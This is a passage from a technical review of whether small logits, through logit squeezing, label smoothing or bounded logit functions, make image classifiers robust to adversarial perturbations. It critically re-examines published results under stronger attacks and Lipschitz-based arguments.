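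Squeezing with noise also differed from adversarial training by increasing the logit gap, which adversarial training decreases. Label smoothing with noise reduced the gap, as adversarial training does, and aligned the gradients of the different classes more strongly. Squeezing, the method that Shafahi and colleagues favoured on CIFAR-10, therefore reached its larger radius partly through the obvious strategy of widening the gap.

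In the adversarially trained MNIST network, about 400 of the 1,024 neurons in the last layer before the logits were inactive on all test images. Roughly 400 were also inactive in the networks trained using squeezing with noise and label smoothing with noise, whereas every neuron in the standardly trained network responded to at least some images. This similarity makes a shared mechanism more plausible, but it doesn't show how robust the networks are.

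### Whether the MNIST figures would survive a stronger attack

The grid uses a single 40-step attack. Under such an attack, the logit-squeezed MNIST network of Mosbach and colleagues scored 70.6%, but a stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 5.0%. The network of Shafahi and colleagues, with a coefficient of 0.5 and noise of 0.5, scored a similar 72.44% under 40 steps.

The two set-ups are similar but define the logit penalty differently. Kannan and colleagues used the average logit norm over the images in a batch. Shafahi and colleagues used the norm of the whole batch of logits treated as one vector, which grows with the square root of the batch size. For 100 images that each have a logit norm of 6, the average is 6 and the batch norm is 60. The same coefficient can therefore penalize logits ten times more strongly in one objective than in the other. Training length also matters, since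 the 72.44% came after 400,000 iterations and the same settings gave only 57.57% after 100,000.

Given these differences, the network of Shafahi and colleagues could have more real robustness than 5%, or it could just as easily have none. For MNIST they report neither random restarts nor the large steps that caused most of the other network's loss of accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the 79% in the grid is robustness and how much is a failure of the attack. The zeros are reliable because a stronger attack cannot raise them. The grid is therefore firm evidence that logit penalties alone give no robustness, but much weaker evidence that adding noise makes them work.

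### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The claim was stronger on CIFAR-10, where logit squeezing with noise reportedly outperformed adversarial training. The noise is on a scale from 0 to 255, and the budget is 8.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unperturbed images | 20-step PGD on cross-entropy | 20-step PGD on logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezing 10, noise 20 | 92.68% | 52.55% | 48.78% |
| Squeezing 10, noise 30 | 90.49% | 52.30% | 49.73% |
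| Label smoothing 0.95, noise 30 | 90.70% | 53.93% | 40.68% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.25% | 45.84% | 46.90% |

The squeezed networks did better than the adversarially trained ones in every column and took far less computation to train. They were trained for 160,000 iterations, whereas 80,000 iterations of seven-step adversarial training take about as much computation as 640,000 iterations of squeezing.

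The label smoothing row should have raised suspicion. Changing only the attack's loss lowered the smoothed network's accuracy by 13 points but barely affected the adversarially trained network. In a network smoothed just as heavily, but with noise of 40 and twice as many iterations, accuracy was 46.82% under one loss and 19.27% under the other. When two attacks with the same budget and number of steps give such different results, the weaker one is missing many adversarial examples, and the stronger one may be missing some too.

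Shafahi and colleagues then ran stronger attacks on one of the squeezed networks, trained with noise of 30. With the cross-entropy loss, nine random restarts lowered its accuracy from 52.3% to 49.86%. Adding steps had a larger effect. With the loss based on the logit gap, accuracy fell from 49.73% at 20 steps to 45.33% at 40, 42.36% at 100 and 40.94% at 1,000. They concede that the network is less robust than the adversarially trained one under such attacks. The model of Mądry and colleagues later kept 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, a tougher test than any the squeezed network faced.

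The 40.94% is still an upper bound. Shafahi and colleagues report restarts with one loss and longer runs with the other, but no test that combines the two. When Mosbach and colleagues combined them, at twice the budget, the accuracy of their squeezed CIFAR-10 network fell to 1.7%. The budgets are too different for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that a stronger attack could lower the 40.94% further.

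Two other checks reassured Shafahi and colleagues more than they should have. The first raised the attack's budget until accuracy fell to 0.00%, to show that PGD still worked on the network. Accuracy was 14.48% at a budget of 50 and 0.13% at 150. But with a budget of 150 out of 255, an attacker can turn any photograph into a plain grey square, so success at that budget is almost no evidence that the attack works at a budget of 8. The second check plotted the loss around eight images along two random directions, and the surface looked smooth. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so it can vary in 3,072 independent directions, and two random directions are very unlikely to pass near the places where an attack gets stuck.

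On CIFAR-100, a dataset of similar photographs in 100 classes, the best squeezed network scored 30.91% under 20 steps of PGD and 26.00% under 200. The adversarially trained network scored 17.08% and 16.50%, but it was a weak baseline because it had trained against only two PGD steps. A smaller network that Summers and Dinneen trained adversarially in the same year reached 23.6% under 20 steps, with a very slightly smaller budget. The squeezed network's accuracy also fell 11 points between the 7-step and 200-step attacks, while the adversarially trained network's fell less than four, so again much of the squeezed network's lead depended on a short attack.

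### Squeezing inside adversarial training

Squeezing may be a poor substitute for adversarial training and still a useful addition to it. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, came to this question through adversarial logit pairing, the penalty on changes in the logits under attack. They suspected that much of its benefit came from making the logits smaller. Expanding the penalty shows why:

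‖z(x) − z(x̃)‖² = ‖z(x)‖² + ‖z(x̃)‖² − 2 z(x) · z(x̃)

The two squared norms are squeezing penalties, and only the last term rewards similarity between the two lists of logits.

In an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, adding the pairing term to adversarial training reduced the variance of the logits from 8.31 to 4.02, which makes a typical logit about 30% smaller. Summers and Dinneen then replaced the pairing term with plain squeezing. At the best strength, squeezing achieved slightly more than half of pairing's gain under a ten-step PGD attack. Adding squeezing to a network that already had the pairing term lowered its accuracy at every strength they tried, as one would expect if pairing already provided most of the benefit of squeezing.

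This comparison is the best evidence from 2019 that smaller logits might add some robustness of their own, because both sides include adversarial training. However, the result relies on a ten-step attack, and the paper does not report stronger attacks on the version that adds only logit squeezing. It does report them for logit pairing and for its final method, which combines mild label smoothing, blended training images, a squeezing penalty and a separate similarity term.

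| Training on CIFAR-10 | 20-step PGD | 1,000-step PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 45.3% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| With adversarial logit pairing | 48.5% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Combined method | 51.0% | 51.1% | 47.9% |
| Label smoothing only, no adversarial images | 34.4% | 7.2% | 8.9% |

Running PGD for a thousand steps barely changed the results for the adversarially trained networks. The gradient-free attack SPSA had more effect, cutting pairing's advantage from 3.2 points to 0.7 and the combined method's from 5.7 to 2.5. Summers and Dinneen conclude that both methods probably mask gradients somewhat, in a way that PGD cannot detect. They ran SPSA on only 1,000 images, so pairing's remaining advantage amounts to seven images and could be chance. The combined method's advantage seems less likely to be chance, but its accuracy on unperturbed images was 68.5%, compared with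 75.8% for adversarial training.

If logit squeezing explains half of logit pairing's gain, and most of pairing's gain disappears under SPSA, then logit size may explain only a small gain in robustness.

### Label smoothing under stronger attacks

Label smoothing narrowed the range of the logits from about 20 to about 1.2. The smoothed network's accuracy under ten PGD steps was 41.7%, close to adversarial training's 46.1%, but a longer attack removed most of that accuracy. On CIFAR-100 and SVHN, 20 steps were enough to reduce the smoothed networks' accuracy to 0.2% and 1.3%.

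Label smoothing bears on the question of logit size because it is a logit penalty in disguise. Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, rewrite the loss on smoothed labels as

cross-entropy on ordinary labels + α · (z_y − average of the other logits)

where α is the probability taken from the true class. For the cat photograph, with a cat logit of 4 and nine others that average −0.44, the penalty at α = 0.1 is 0.1 × 4.44 = 0.44. It acts on gaps, so adding a constant to every logit doesn't change it. They also proposed variants, one of which gives the whole of α to the lowest-scoring class, and reported better accuracy under several attacks, including FGSM and an iterative version of it.

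Their theoretical example shows how smoothing could help without logit size having anything to do with it. They consider a linear classifier with two classes and independent, normally distributed features, where feature j has mean ±μ_j and standard deviation σ_j. With weights w, its accuracy under an attack of size ε is

Ψ( (w · μ − ε‖w‖₁) / √(Σ σ_j² w_j²) )

where Ψ is the cumulative normal distribution. Halving all the weights halves every logit and leaves this accuracy unchanged. The most robust classifier gives no weight to features whose mean is smaller than ε, because the attacker can reverse those. In their simulations, smoothing outperformed the classifier that is best on unperturbed data. Whatever it gained there must have come from a different balance between the features, as the size of the weights has no effect.

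The most thorough re-evaluation is *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, which used a smoothing strength of 0.9 on CIFAR-10 because that gave the highest accuracy under PGD. Its version of the smoothing formula sets the targets at 0.19 for the true class and 0.09 for each of the other nine, which corresponds to a logit gap of log(0.19/0.09), or 0.75. The measured logits were among the smallest in this literature, running from about −0.08 to 0.7, compared with −5 to 15 after standard training.

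| Attack on CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Label smoothing only | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| 20-step PGD | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| 20-step PGD on the logit gap, one rival class at a time | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| Self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| PGD from 20 varied starting points | 0.15% | 49.13% |
| PGD images made on a standardly trained network | 8.15% | 85.15% |

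In the first two rows, a single large step fooled the smoothed network more often than 20 small ones, which is a warning sign. The attack in the fifth row, which chooses starting points that spread the logits in different directions, reduced that network's accuracy to 0.15%. The adversarially trained network was about two points less accurate under this attack than under ordinary PGD.

In the last row, images made to fool an ordinary network, without any knowledge of the smoothed one, fooled the smoothed network nine times out of ten. They barely affected the adversarially trained network, which classified 86.83% of unperturbed images correctly. The smoothed network therefore still had adversarial examples within the budget, but its own gradients led away from them.

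Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, offer an explanation for the misleading gradients. An attack on the logit gap follows the sum of two gradients, one that raises the logit of the highest-scoring wrong class and one that lowers the true class's logit. If the two point in different directions and one is much larger, the attack effectively follows the larger one alone. In their one-dimensional illustration, the image sits at 0 and the perturbation limit is 2. Lowering the true class's logit moves the attack to +2, where the prediction is still correct, but the adversarial example is at −2, in the direction that raises the wrong class's logit. They argue that smoothing encourages this because it makes the logits of the wrong classes nearly uniform, which flattens their gradients.

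Their attack uses one of the two gradients for its first 20 steps, alternating between them with each restart, and the full gap for the remaining 80 steps. A network with standard training and label smoothing of 0.5 had 10.86% accuracy under ordinary PGD with five restarts and 0.00% under this attack.

A network can easily look robust under weak attacks whether its training penalises large logit gaps, as ordinary label smoothing does, or rewards them. Negative label smoothing rewards them by setting the true class's target above 1 and the others below 0. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023) reports that, in almost every case, untargeted FGSM and PGD attacks succeeded substantially less often on networks trained with negative smoothing than on networks trained with ordinary smoothing or none. Very large logits can stall PGD by themselves, so without tests against stronger attacks this result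 is not evidence that large gaps protect a network.

### Label smoothing inside adversarial training

Smoothing can also inflate the results of adversarial training, and how much depends on the attack used in training. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on one-step adversarial examples that started from a large random displacement. Without smoothing, 20-step PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Raising only the smoothing strength, to 0.75, increased the measured accuracy to about 75%. The effect was much smaller when they trained on a ten-step attack.

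Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern in published defences. Three that combine adversarial training with smoothed or altered labels had accuracies of 73.05%, 69.35% and 61.20% under PGD, well above the 45.32% of ordinary adversarial training. Under the attack that separates the two gradients, they scored 45.07%, 42.16% and 39.39%, so two of the three were less robust than ordinary adversarial training, which scored 44.70%.

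They also ran the best-controlled comparison, adversarially training the same architecture with and without smoothing. Accuracy under PGD was 51.15% with smoothing and 45.32% without it. Under the stronger attack, accuracy was 44.54% with smoothing and 44.70% without it. Limiting the logit gap had made the network harder to attack with PGD but no more robust.

Gowal and colleagues also found no benefit from smoothing the labels of the additional images in their adversarial training. Another classifier had produced those labels, and the researchers hoped smoothing would offset its errors, but robust accuracy fell and showed no clear relation to the strength of the smoothing.

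## The Lipschitz explanation and bounded logits, 2020

The 2019 experiments did not explain why small logits should protect a network. In *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020) proposed an explanation based on the training loss. Training with cross-entropy encourages ever larger logits, and a function that produces very large logits for images of different classes has to be very steep somewhere between them. Steepness is usually measured by the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which a function's output can change relative to its input. If cross-entropy raises this constant, a penalty that stops the logits from growing should limit the increase.

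### The best logits under each loss

The argument assumes a network flexible enough to give every training image any logits. Training then amounts to finding, separately for each image, the ten logits that minimise the loss. With ordinary targets, a wider logit gap always lowers the loss, so no finite logits are optimal.

Suppose a photograph of a cat and one of a dog are a distance d apart, and the network gives each a logit gap of m in favour of its own class. The cat logit minus the dog logit then falls from m at the first photograph to −m at the second, so its slope somewhere between them is at least 2m/d, which grows without limit as m does. Kanai and colleagues conclude that the function with the lowest possible cross-entropy has no finite Lipschitz constant, so a small perturbation can change its logits a lot.

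Label smoothing makes the optimum finite, because the loss is lowest when the softmax probabilities equal the smoothed targets. The softmax makes the ratio of two probabilities equal to exp(z_y − z_k), so for M classes and a strength of α the optimal gap is

z_y − z_k = log( (1 − α)(M − 1) / α )

For ten classes, the logit gap is 4.4 at a smoothing strength of 0.1, 6.8 at 0.01 and 2.2 at 0.5. Smoothing determines the gap but not the norm, although a gap of 4.4 requires a norm of at least 4.2.

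Logit squeezing has a finite optimum too, though no simple formula gives it. Take a penalty of (λ/2)‖z‖². At the minimum, the pull of the cross-entropy on each logit balances the pull of the penalty, which gives

λ z_y = 1 − p_y  and  λ z_k = −p_k for each wrong class k

By symmetry the nine wrong classes share the remaining probability equally. Subtracting the second equation from the first and writing g for the gap leaves one equation to solve:

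g · (exp(g) + 9) = 10/λ

With λ = 0.05, the right side is 200 and the gap is about 3.8. The true class then has a logit of 3.4, the others have −0.38 each, and the network's confidence is 83%. Making the penalty ten times weaker only widens the gap to 5.8.

### Dividing the gap by the Lipschitz constant

The step from a large Lipschitz constant to poor robustness needs more care. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, had already proved how the constant limits an attacker. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of logits, with Euclidean distances for both images and logits. A perturbation δ can then move the vector by at most L‖δ‖. It closes the gap fastest by splitting this movement equally between lowering the true class's logit and raising a rival's, which changes the gap by √2 · L‖δ‖. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

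‖δ‖ < (logit gap) / (√2 · L)

This is the linearised radius, but it uses the steepest slope anywhere instead of the slope at the image. The change makes the radius a guarantee instead of an estimate, but usually also makes it much smaller.

The logit gap stands on top of this fraction, and if the optimal logits are infinite, the gap is infinite along with L. Infinity divided by infinity says nothing about robustness. The cat and the dog give a definite answer if we keep m finite. The difference between their logits changes by 2m, so L must be at least √2 · m/d, and the guaranteed radius is at most

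m / (√2 · √2 · m/d) = d/2

The gap m cancels, so whatever its size, the best a network can do is put the boundary halfway between the two photographs. Smoothing and squeezing limit m, which removes one reason for a high Lipschitz constant but reduces the gap just as much.

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point for networks in general. Dividing any network's logits by its Lipschitz constant L gives a network with a constant of 1 and the same accuracy and robustness. The paper also studies networks whose layers keep the constant at or below 1 throughout training. When such a network has two classes and a single output, no perturbation smaller than the output's absolute value can change the predicted class. Larger outputs therefore mean more robustness in these networks, which is the reverse of the hypothesis that Kanai and colleagues set out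 to explain.

The first half of the argument is also weak, at least for real training runs, which stop long before any logit becomes infinite. Squared error has a finite optimum, with an output of 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. If the location of the optimum determined the Lipschitz constant, squared error should give a much smaller constant than cross-entropy. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) compared the two losses and found the bounds only marginally lower under squared error. The comparison used a network with a single hidden layer of 256 neurons and a very simple dataset, so the result may not carry over to large image classifiers.

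Even an accurate Lipschitz constant can be a poor guide to robustness, because the formula gives only a lower bound on the size of the perturbation needed to change the prediction. A function may be very steep in a region that no attack on a real image reaches. For a small convolutional network with standard training, Tsuzuku and colleagues could rule out adversarial perturbations up to a median Euclidean length of 0.012, while the perturbations that an attack found had a median length of 0.97, about 80 times longer. Most of the difference came from their bound on L, which combined bounds for the separate layers because computing L exactly for a whole network is intractable.

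The bound becomes useful when training directly increases the ratio of the gap to L. Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2 · c · L to every wrong logit during training, where c is the radius they want to guarantee. The network can then lower its loss only by making the gap large compared with L. Multiplying all the logits by ten doesn't change the ratio, because L also grows tenfold. The median guaranteed radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02.

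The scale of the logits could still matter through its effect on training. When Béthune and colleagues held the Lipschitz constant at 1 and multiplied the outputs by a factor before computing the cross-entropy, the factor determined which function the network learned. A large factor led the network to fit the training images closely, while a small one gave larger guaranteed radii and lower accuracy. A penalty on logit size might shift an ordinary network in the same direction as a small factor, but the argument about infinite optima doesn't establish that it does.

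### Norms above seven

Kanai and colleagues then trained CIFAR-10 networks with squeezing and smoothing at many strengths to measure how robustness varies with logit size. They computed each network's average logit norm on unperturbed images and attacked it with 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 4/255, half the usual budget. Networks with an average norm above about seven had almost zero robust accuracy.

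The zero accuracies are reliable, but they are weaker evidence about logit size than they seem. By the formula above, a norm of seven corresponds to label smoothing with a strength of only about 0.006, assuming that training reaches the optimum and that the logits average zero. The networks with norms above seven may be those trained with almost no penalty, which were already known to have no robustness. Below seven, the accuracies were measured using PGD with the cross-entropy loss, the kind of attack that had previously overestimated the robustness of networks trained with logit squeezing and label smoothing.

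A third group of networks tested small logits more directly. These passed their ten raw scores through the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1, and multiplied the results by a constant γ before the softmax:

logit_k = γ · tanh(z_k)

No logit can exceed γ in absolute value. The loss is lowest when the true class's logit is γ and all the others are −γ, but tanh only approaches these limits as its input goes to plus or minus infinity. Training with cross-entropy therefore keeps increasing the magnitude of the tanh inputs, which Kanai and colleagues call pre-logits, while the logits stay small.

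These networks were vulnerable whenever their pre-logits were large, even if their logits were small. This is to be expected because tanh is an increasing function, so the class with the largest pre-logit also has the largest logit. Removing the tanh from a trained network would therefore leave its predictions unchanged on all images, including perturbed ones, apart from rounding errors. The same classifier would have a small logit norm with the tanh and a large one without it. The experiment is therefore clear evidence that small logits are not sufficient for robustness, and Kanai and colleagues interpret it the same way.

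### A function that turns back

What they wanted instead was a function that keeps its own inputs small. Their bounded logit function is

g(z) = 2{ zσ(z) + σ(z) − zσ(z)² } − 1, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Rearranging the terms makes its shape easier to see:

g(z) = tanh(z/2) + 2z · σ(z)(1 − σ(z))

The first term is an S-shaped curve. The second adds a bump for positive z and a matching dip for negative z, both of which fade far from zero. As z increases from zero, g rises to a peak of about 1.2 at z ≈ 2.4, then falls back towards 1. For negative z, it has a trough of about −1.2 at z ≈ −2.4.

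The network uses γ · g(z_k) as its logits. Cross-entropy is lowest when the true class's logit is as high as possible and the others are as low as possible, which here requires a pre-logit of 2.4 for the true class and −2.4 for every other class. Raising the true class's pre-logit beyond 2.4 would lower its logit and increase the loss. The optimal logits and pre-logits are therefore finite, and the optimal pre-logits don't depend on γ. In the trained networks, the largest pre-logit had a magnitude of about 2.4 for every γ. These networks were also more accurate under PGD than the squeezed ones.

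As a control, Kanai and colleagues had the network learn γ along with its weights. Minimising cross-entropy pushes γ upward, so the logits grew and the advantage in robust accuracy disappeared. Both versions used a function of the same shape, so the fixed version's advantage came from the limit on scale during training.

However, a function with a peak can mislead an attack. Suppose the true class has a pre-logit of 5 and therefore a logit of 1.05γ. An attack that follows the gradient to reduce that logit will increase the pre-logit further, which can never bring the logit below γ. The attack should instead decrease the pre-logit past the peak, but this raises the logit at first.

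To check for this, Kanai and colleagues replaced the bounded function with a tanh in the trained networks, generated PGD images on the altered networks, and tested them on the originals. The replacement hardly changed accuracy on unperturbed images, which stayed at 94.58% for the standardly trained network and rose from 82.42% to 83.38% for the adversarially trained one. The images made with tanh fooled the standardly trained network more often than ordinary PGD images only at budgets above 10/255, and they were no more effective against the adversarially trained network. The far side of the peak is thus not the main reason for the high PGD accuracy. This check covers only distortion from the function itself, but the rest of the network can also distort the loss, as happened in the squeezed networks of 2018.

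Of the methods that Kanai and colleagues combined with adversarial training, the bounded function did best against ordinary 100-step PGD on both of their CIFAR-10 architectures. It also beat TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its perturbed version. When the models were trained without adversarial images, label smoothing did best on ResNet-18 and the bounded function did best on the larger WideResNet.

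### Attacks that use no gradients

Because logit squeezing had been found to mask gradients, Kanai and colleagues added two attacks that don't compute gradients, SPSA and Square Attack. Square Attack used 5,000 queries per attack. SPSA ran for only ten iterations on CIFAR-10 because a full-strength version required too much computation. The perturbation budget was 8/255.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, SPSA | ResNet-18, Square | WideResNet, SPSA | WideResNet, Square |
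|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Standard, squeezing | 23.5% | 20.1% | 42.1% | 30.2% |
| Standard, label smoothing | 24.9% | 27.6% | 16.3% | 38.4% |
| Standard, bounded function | 23.4% | 31.7% | 13.9% | 30.8% |
| Adversarial | 56.6% | 54.5% | 60.6% | 59.7% |
| Adversarial, squeezing | 56.8% | 55.4% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| Adversarial, label smoothing | 56.6% | 55.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
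| Adversarial, bounded function | 58.7% | 53.8% | 62.3% | 60.9% |
| TRADES | 57.4% | 55.3% | 61.3% | 59.4% |

Among the networks given standard training, both attacks almost completely defeated those without a penalty but failed on a good share of images against those with one. Kanai and colleagues infer that limiting logit size does more than obscure gradients. That much is fair, because Square Attack does not use gradients, so misleading gradients alone would not have stopped it.

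But attacks that don't use gradients can fail too. Square Attack keeps a change only if it reduces the gap, so it can get stuck even when a combination of changes would fool the network. The variation in scores suggests that some searches were incomplete. On WideResNet, squeezing scored 26 points higher than label smoothing under SPSA but 8 points lower under Square Attack. Kanai and colleagues also chose the penalty strength separately for each attack, so the two results may come from different networks.

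Longer attacks with many restarts had already defeated the squeezed networks of Mosbach and colleagues, so much of the 14 to 42% in the table may be due to attacks failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

The results for adversarially trained networks are more interesting because those networks are already robust. The bounded function raised their accuracy by 2.1 and 1.7 points under SPSA. Under Square Attack, it gained 1.2 points on WideResNet but lost 0.7 on ResNet-18, where accuracy fell from 54.5% to 53.8%, the lowest of the five adversarially trained versions. Gains of a point or two are hard to trust because each number comes from one training run per setting, and the methods with a penalty had several settings to choose from while plain adversarial training had none. None of these networks was tested against the full AutoAttack suite, which Croce and Hein had published the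 same year.

On MNIST, adding the bounded function to adversarial training helped only slightly. At a budget of 0.15, accuracy under Square Attack rose from 91.4% to 92.1% for the smaller of two networks and from 97.9% to 98.0% for the larger one.

### Smaller layer norms

To connect robustness with steepness, Kanai and colleagues measured the convolution layers of ResNet-18. For each layer they computed the ℓ∞ operator norm, which is the most that any single output can change when every input changes by at most 1. Multiplying the norms of successive layers gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the chain. These are the averages over the layers:

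| Training of ResNet-18 | No penalty | Squeezing | Label smoothing | Bounded function | Bounded function, learned γ | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.6 | 17.1 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 20.1 | not applicable |
| Adversarial | 17.1 | 16.5 | 11.4 | 4.4 | 16.8 | 13.3 |

Norms were smaller with every fixed limit on the logits, though none of the methods penalises large weights in these layers. The largest drop, from 17.1 to 4.4, occurred with adversarial training, and Kanai and colleagues suggest that this drop explains why the bounded function did best in that setting.

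The two tables don't fit together very well. The network with an average norm of 4.4 is the same kind that lost 0.7 points under Square Attack. A drop from 17.1 to 4.4 in each of 17 convolution layers would reduce the product of the layer norms by a factor of about ten billion. If that product were a usable measure of sensitivity, one would expect the drop to have some effect on robust accuracy. Standard training with label smoothing also produced smaller norms than adversarial training without a penalty (10.1 against 17.1), but the resulting network was far less robust.

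Batch normalisation probably accounts for much of the mismatch. ResNet-18 follows its convolutions with layers that divide each channel by its standard deviation. If training halves a convolution's weights, its norm and the standard deviation of its output both halve, so the two layers together still compute the same function.

Tsuzuku and colleagues had observed this in 2018. On SVHN, they compared ordinary weight decay with two methods that restrain the norms of individual layers, and measured accuracy under perturbations of Euclidean length 0.5. Weight decay scored 20.98%, and the other two scored 20.35% and 17.92%. Their own training method, which includes batch normalisation in its estimate of L and enforces a large gap relative to L, scored 55.11%, but lowered accuracy on unperturbed images by about two points. The attack was not especially strong, with 100 iterations and no restarts,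 but the order makes sense because the other methods only shrank the layers, while theirs increased the ratio of the gap to L.

Kanai and colleagues end by calling it an open question why small logits can improve robustness. Their Lipschitz argument gives a reason for logits to grow under cross-entropy and for steepness to grow with them, but it doesn't explain why a logit penalty should reduce steepness faster than it reduces the logit gap.

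### The case for larger gaps

Two years later, some of the same researchers turned to the fraction's numerator, the logit gap. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) give an ℓ∞ version of the guarantee. An image is safe if its logit gap exceeds ε times the sum of two Lipschitz constants, the one for the true class's logit and the largest one for any logit. They conclude that gaps should be large while the constants stay small.

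Several variants of adversarial training give more weight to images near the decision boundary. Most of them were more accurate than plain adversarial training under PGD but less accurate under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, plain adversarial training scored 48.0% under AutoAttack, while two of the variants, GAIRAT and MAIL, scored 37.7% and 39.6%. These variants' logit gaps on perturbed training images were concentrated near zero, so in this comparison the networks with smaller gaps were less robust.

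The remedy was a different loss for the hardest images in each batch, those with the smallest gaps:

loss = log(1 + exp(−z_y)) + Σ_{k≠y} log(1 + exp(z_k))

This loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and it pushes the true logit up and the others down harder than cross-entropy. In a simplified model of training, the gap between the true logit and the others eventually becomes twice as wide as under cross-entropy. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it was 1.87 times as wide. Applying the loss to the hardest 40% of images raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.0% to 49.4%, averaged over three runs whose scores varied by only a few tenths of a point. On a WideResNet, accuracy rose from 51.9% to 53.1%.

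Because Lipschitz constants are hard to compute, *One-vs-the-Rest Loss* replaced them with the size of the logits' gradients at each image and counted the images whose gap was too small to be safe by that estimate. Methods with many such images tended to have low accuracy under AutoAttack. The new loss left fewer of them than plain adversarial training because it widened the gaps without a matching increase in the gradients. Using it on every image widened the gaps further but also increased the difference between training and test accuracy under attack. Robust accuracy on test images was highest when the loss was used on 40% of the images.

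## Whether logit size carries the robustness: distributions and distillation, 2021

Adversarial training makes networks more robust while narrowing their logit gaps, but the one-vs-the-rest loss did so by widening them. This conflict is easier to understand by comparing individual images instead of dataset averages. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) tracked the distribution of individual images' logits during training. They then trained new networks to reproduce a robust network's logits, which directly tests whether logits of the right size are enough to make a network robust.

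They trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs (passes through the training set), with three random starts. Adversarial training used ten PGD steps of 2/255 within the usual budget of 8/255. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack's two self-adjusting versions of PGD, and checked on a few networks that the full AutoAttack gave similar figures. One of these two attacks is unaffected by the scale of the logits, so the measurements are more trustworthy than most from 2018 and 2019.

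| Training | CIFAR-10, unperturbed | CIFAR-10, under attack | CIFAR-100, unperturbed | CIFAR-100, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.5% | 0.00% | 76.1% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, 40 epochs | 74.0% | 41.5% | 49.1% | 19.3% |

### Logits over 200 epochs

During standard training, the maximum logit rose on almost all training images, and its values soon formed a nearly symmetric distribution around a high mean. During adversarial training, it rose on some images but stayed low on most, so the distribution had a low mean and a long tail of high values. The logit gaps followed the same pattern. In the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the most common gap was about zero and few gaps exceeded five.

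The two training methods differed in the same way on CIFAR-100. Both kinds of network had larger maximum logits than on CIFAR-10, but the networks with standard training had smaller gaps, which Seguin and colleagues attribute to the harder task. The confidence a given gap produces also depends on the number of classes. If all the wrong classes have equal logits, a confidence of 90% requires a gap of 4.4 with ten classes and 6.8 with 100. Logit sizes are therefore hard to compare across datasets, even when the networks and training are the same.

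### Larger gaps on the robust images

Robust networks have smaller logit gaps than standard ones. Within a single adversarially trained network, however, Seguin and colleagues found that images with larger gaps were far more likely to withstand the attack, while most images with small gaps were not robust. In the standardly trained networks, even the largest gaps gave no protection.

The linearised radius, which is the logit gap divided by the gradient gap, accounts for both patterns. Suppose the gradient gap is 10,000 for every image in a standard network and 40 for every image in a robust one. With a budget of 8/255, an image is safe by this estimate if its logit gap exceeds about 314 in the standard network or 1.25 in the robust one. No image in the standard network has a logit gap near 314, so the attack always succeeds, even on images with a gap of 15. In the robust network, an image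 with a gap of 3 is safe and one with a gap of 0.5 is not. The difference in robustness between the networks therefore comes mostly from their gradient gaps, while differences between images in the same network come from their logit gaps.

Seguin and colleagues also claim that a network needs small logit gaps to be robust overall. Their measurements don't support this, and scaling up a robust network's logits would widen every gap without making the network less robust.

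In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested the within-network pattern much more widely, on 32 robustly trained networks, most from RobustBench. They used the FAB attack to estimate each test image's distance from the nearest change of prediction, and compared this distance with the gap between the two largest logits using Kendall's rank correlation. This correlation is the share of image pairs that both measures put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

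The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the 32 networks, so their logit gaps put 84% to 92.5% of image pairs in the right order. For the other two, it was only 0.43 and 0.28. One of these had a robust accuracy of 63.89%, among the highest in the comparison, and across all the networks the strength of the correlation did not depend on robust accuracy. A network can therefore be very robust even if its logit gaps are a poor guide to which images are safe. For the two exceptions, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to predict the distance, using the features that feed the last layer. This raised the correlations to 0.62 and 0.57, so those features contained information about distance that the logit gap did not reflect.

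Multiplying a network's logits by a constant would not change any of these correlations, because they depend on how an image's gap compares with the gaps of other images in the same network. They are therefore no reason to prefer small or large logits overall.

### Confidence under attack

Robust networks also tend to be less confident when an attack makes them wrong. Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, derived this from the loss that adversarial training minimises. Suppose an attack can make the network assign a probability of at least p to a wrong class. The true class then has a probability of at most 1 − p, so the cross-entropy is at least −log(1 − p). If the average worst-case loss is low, this cannot happen on many images:

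share of images with a confident error ≤ average worst-case loss / −log(1 − p)

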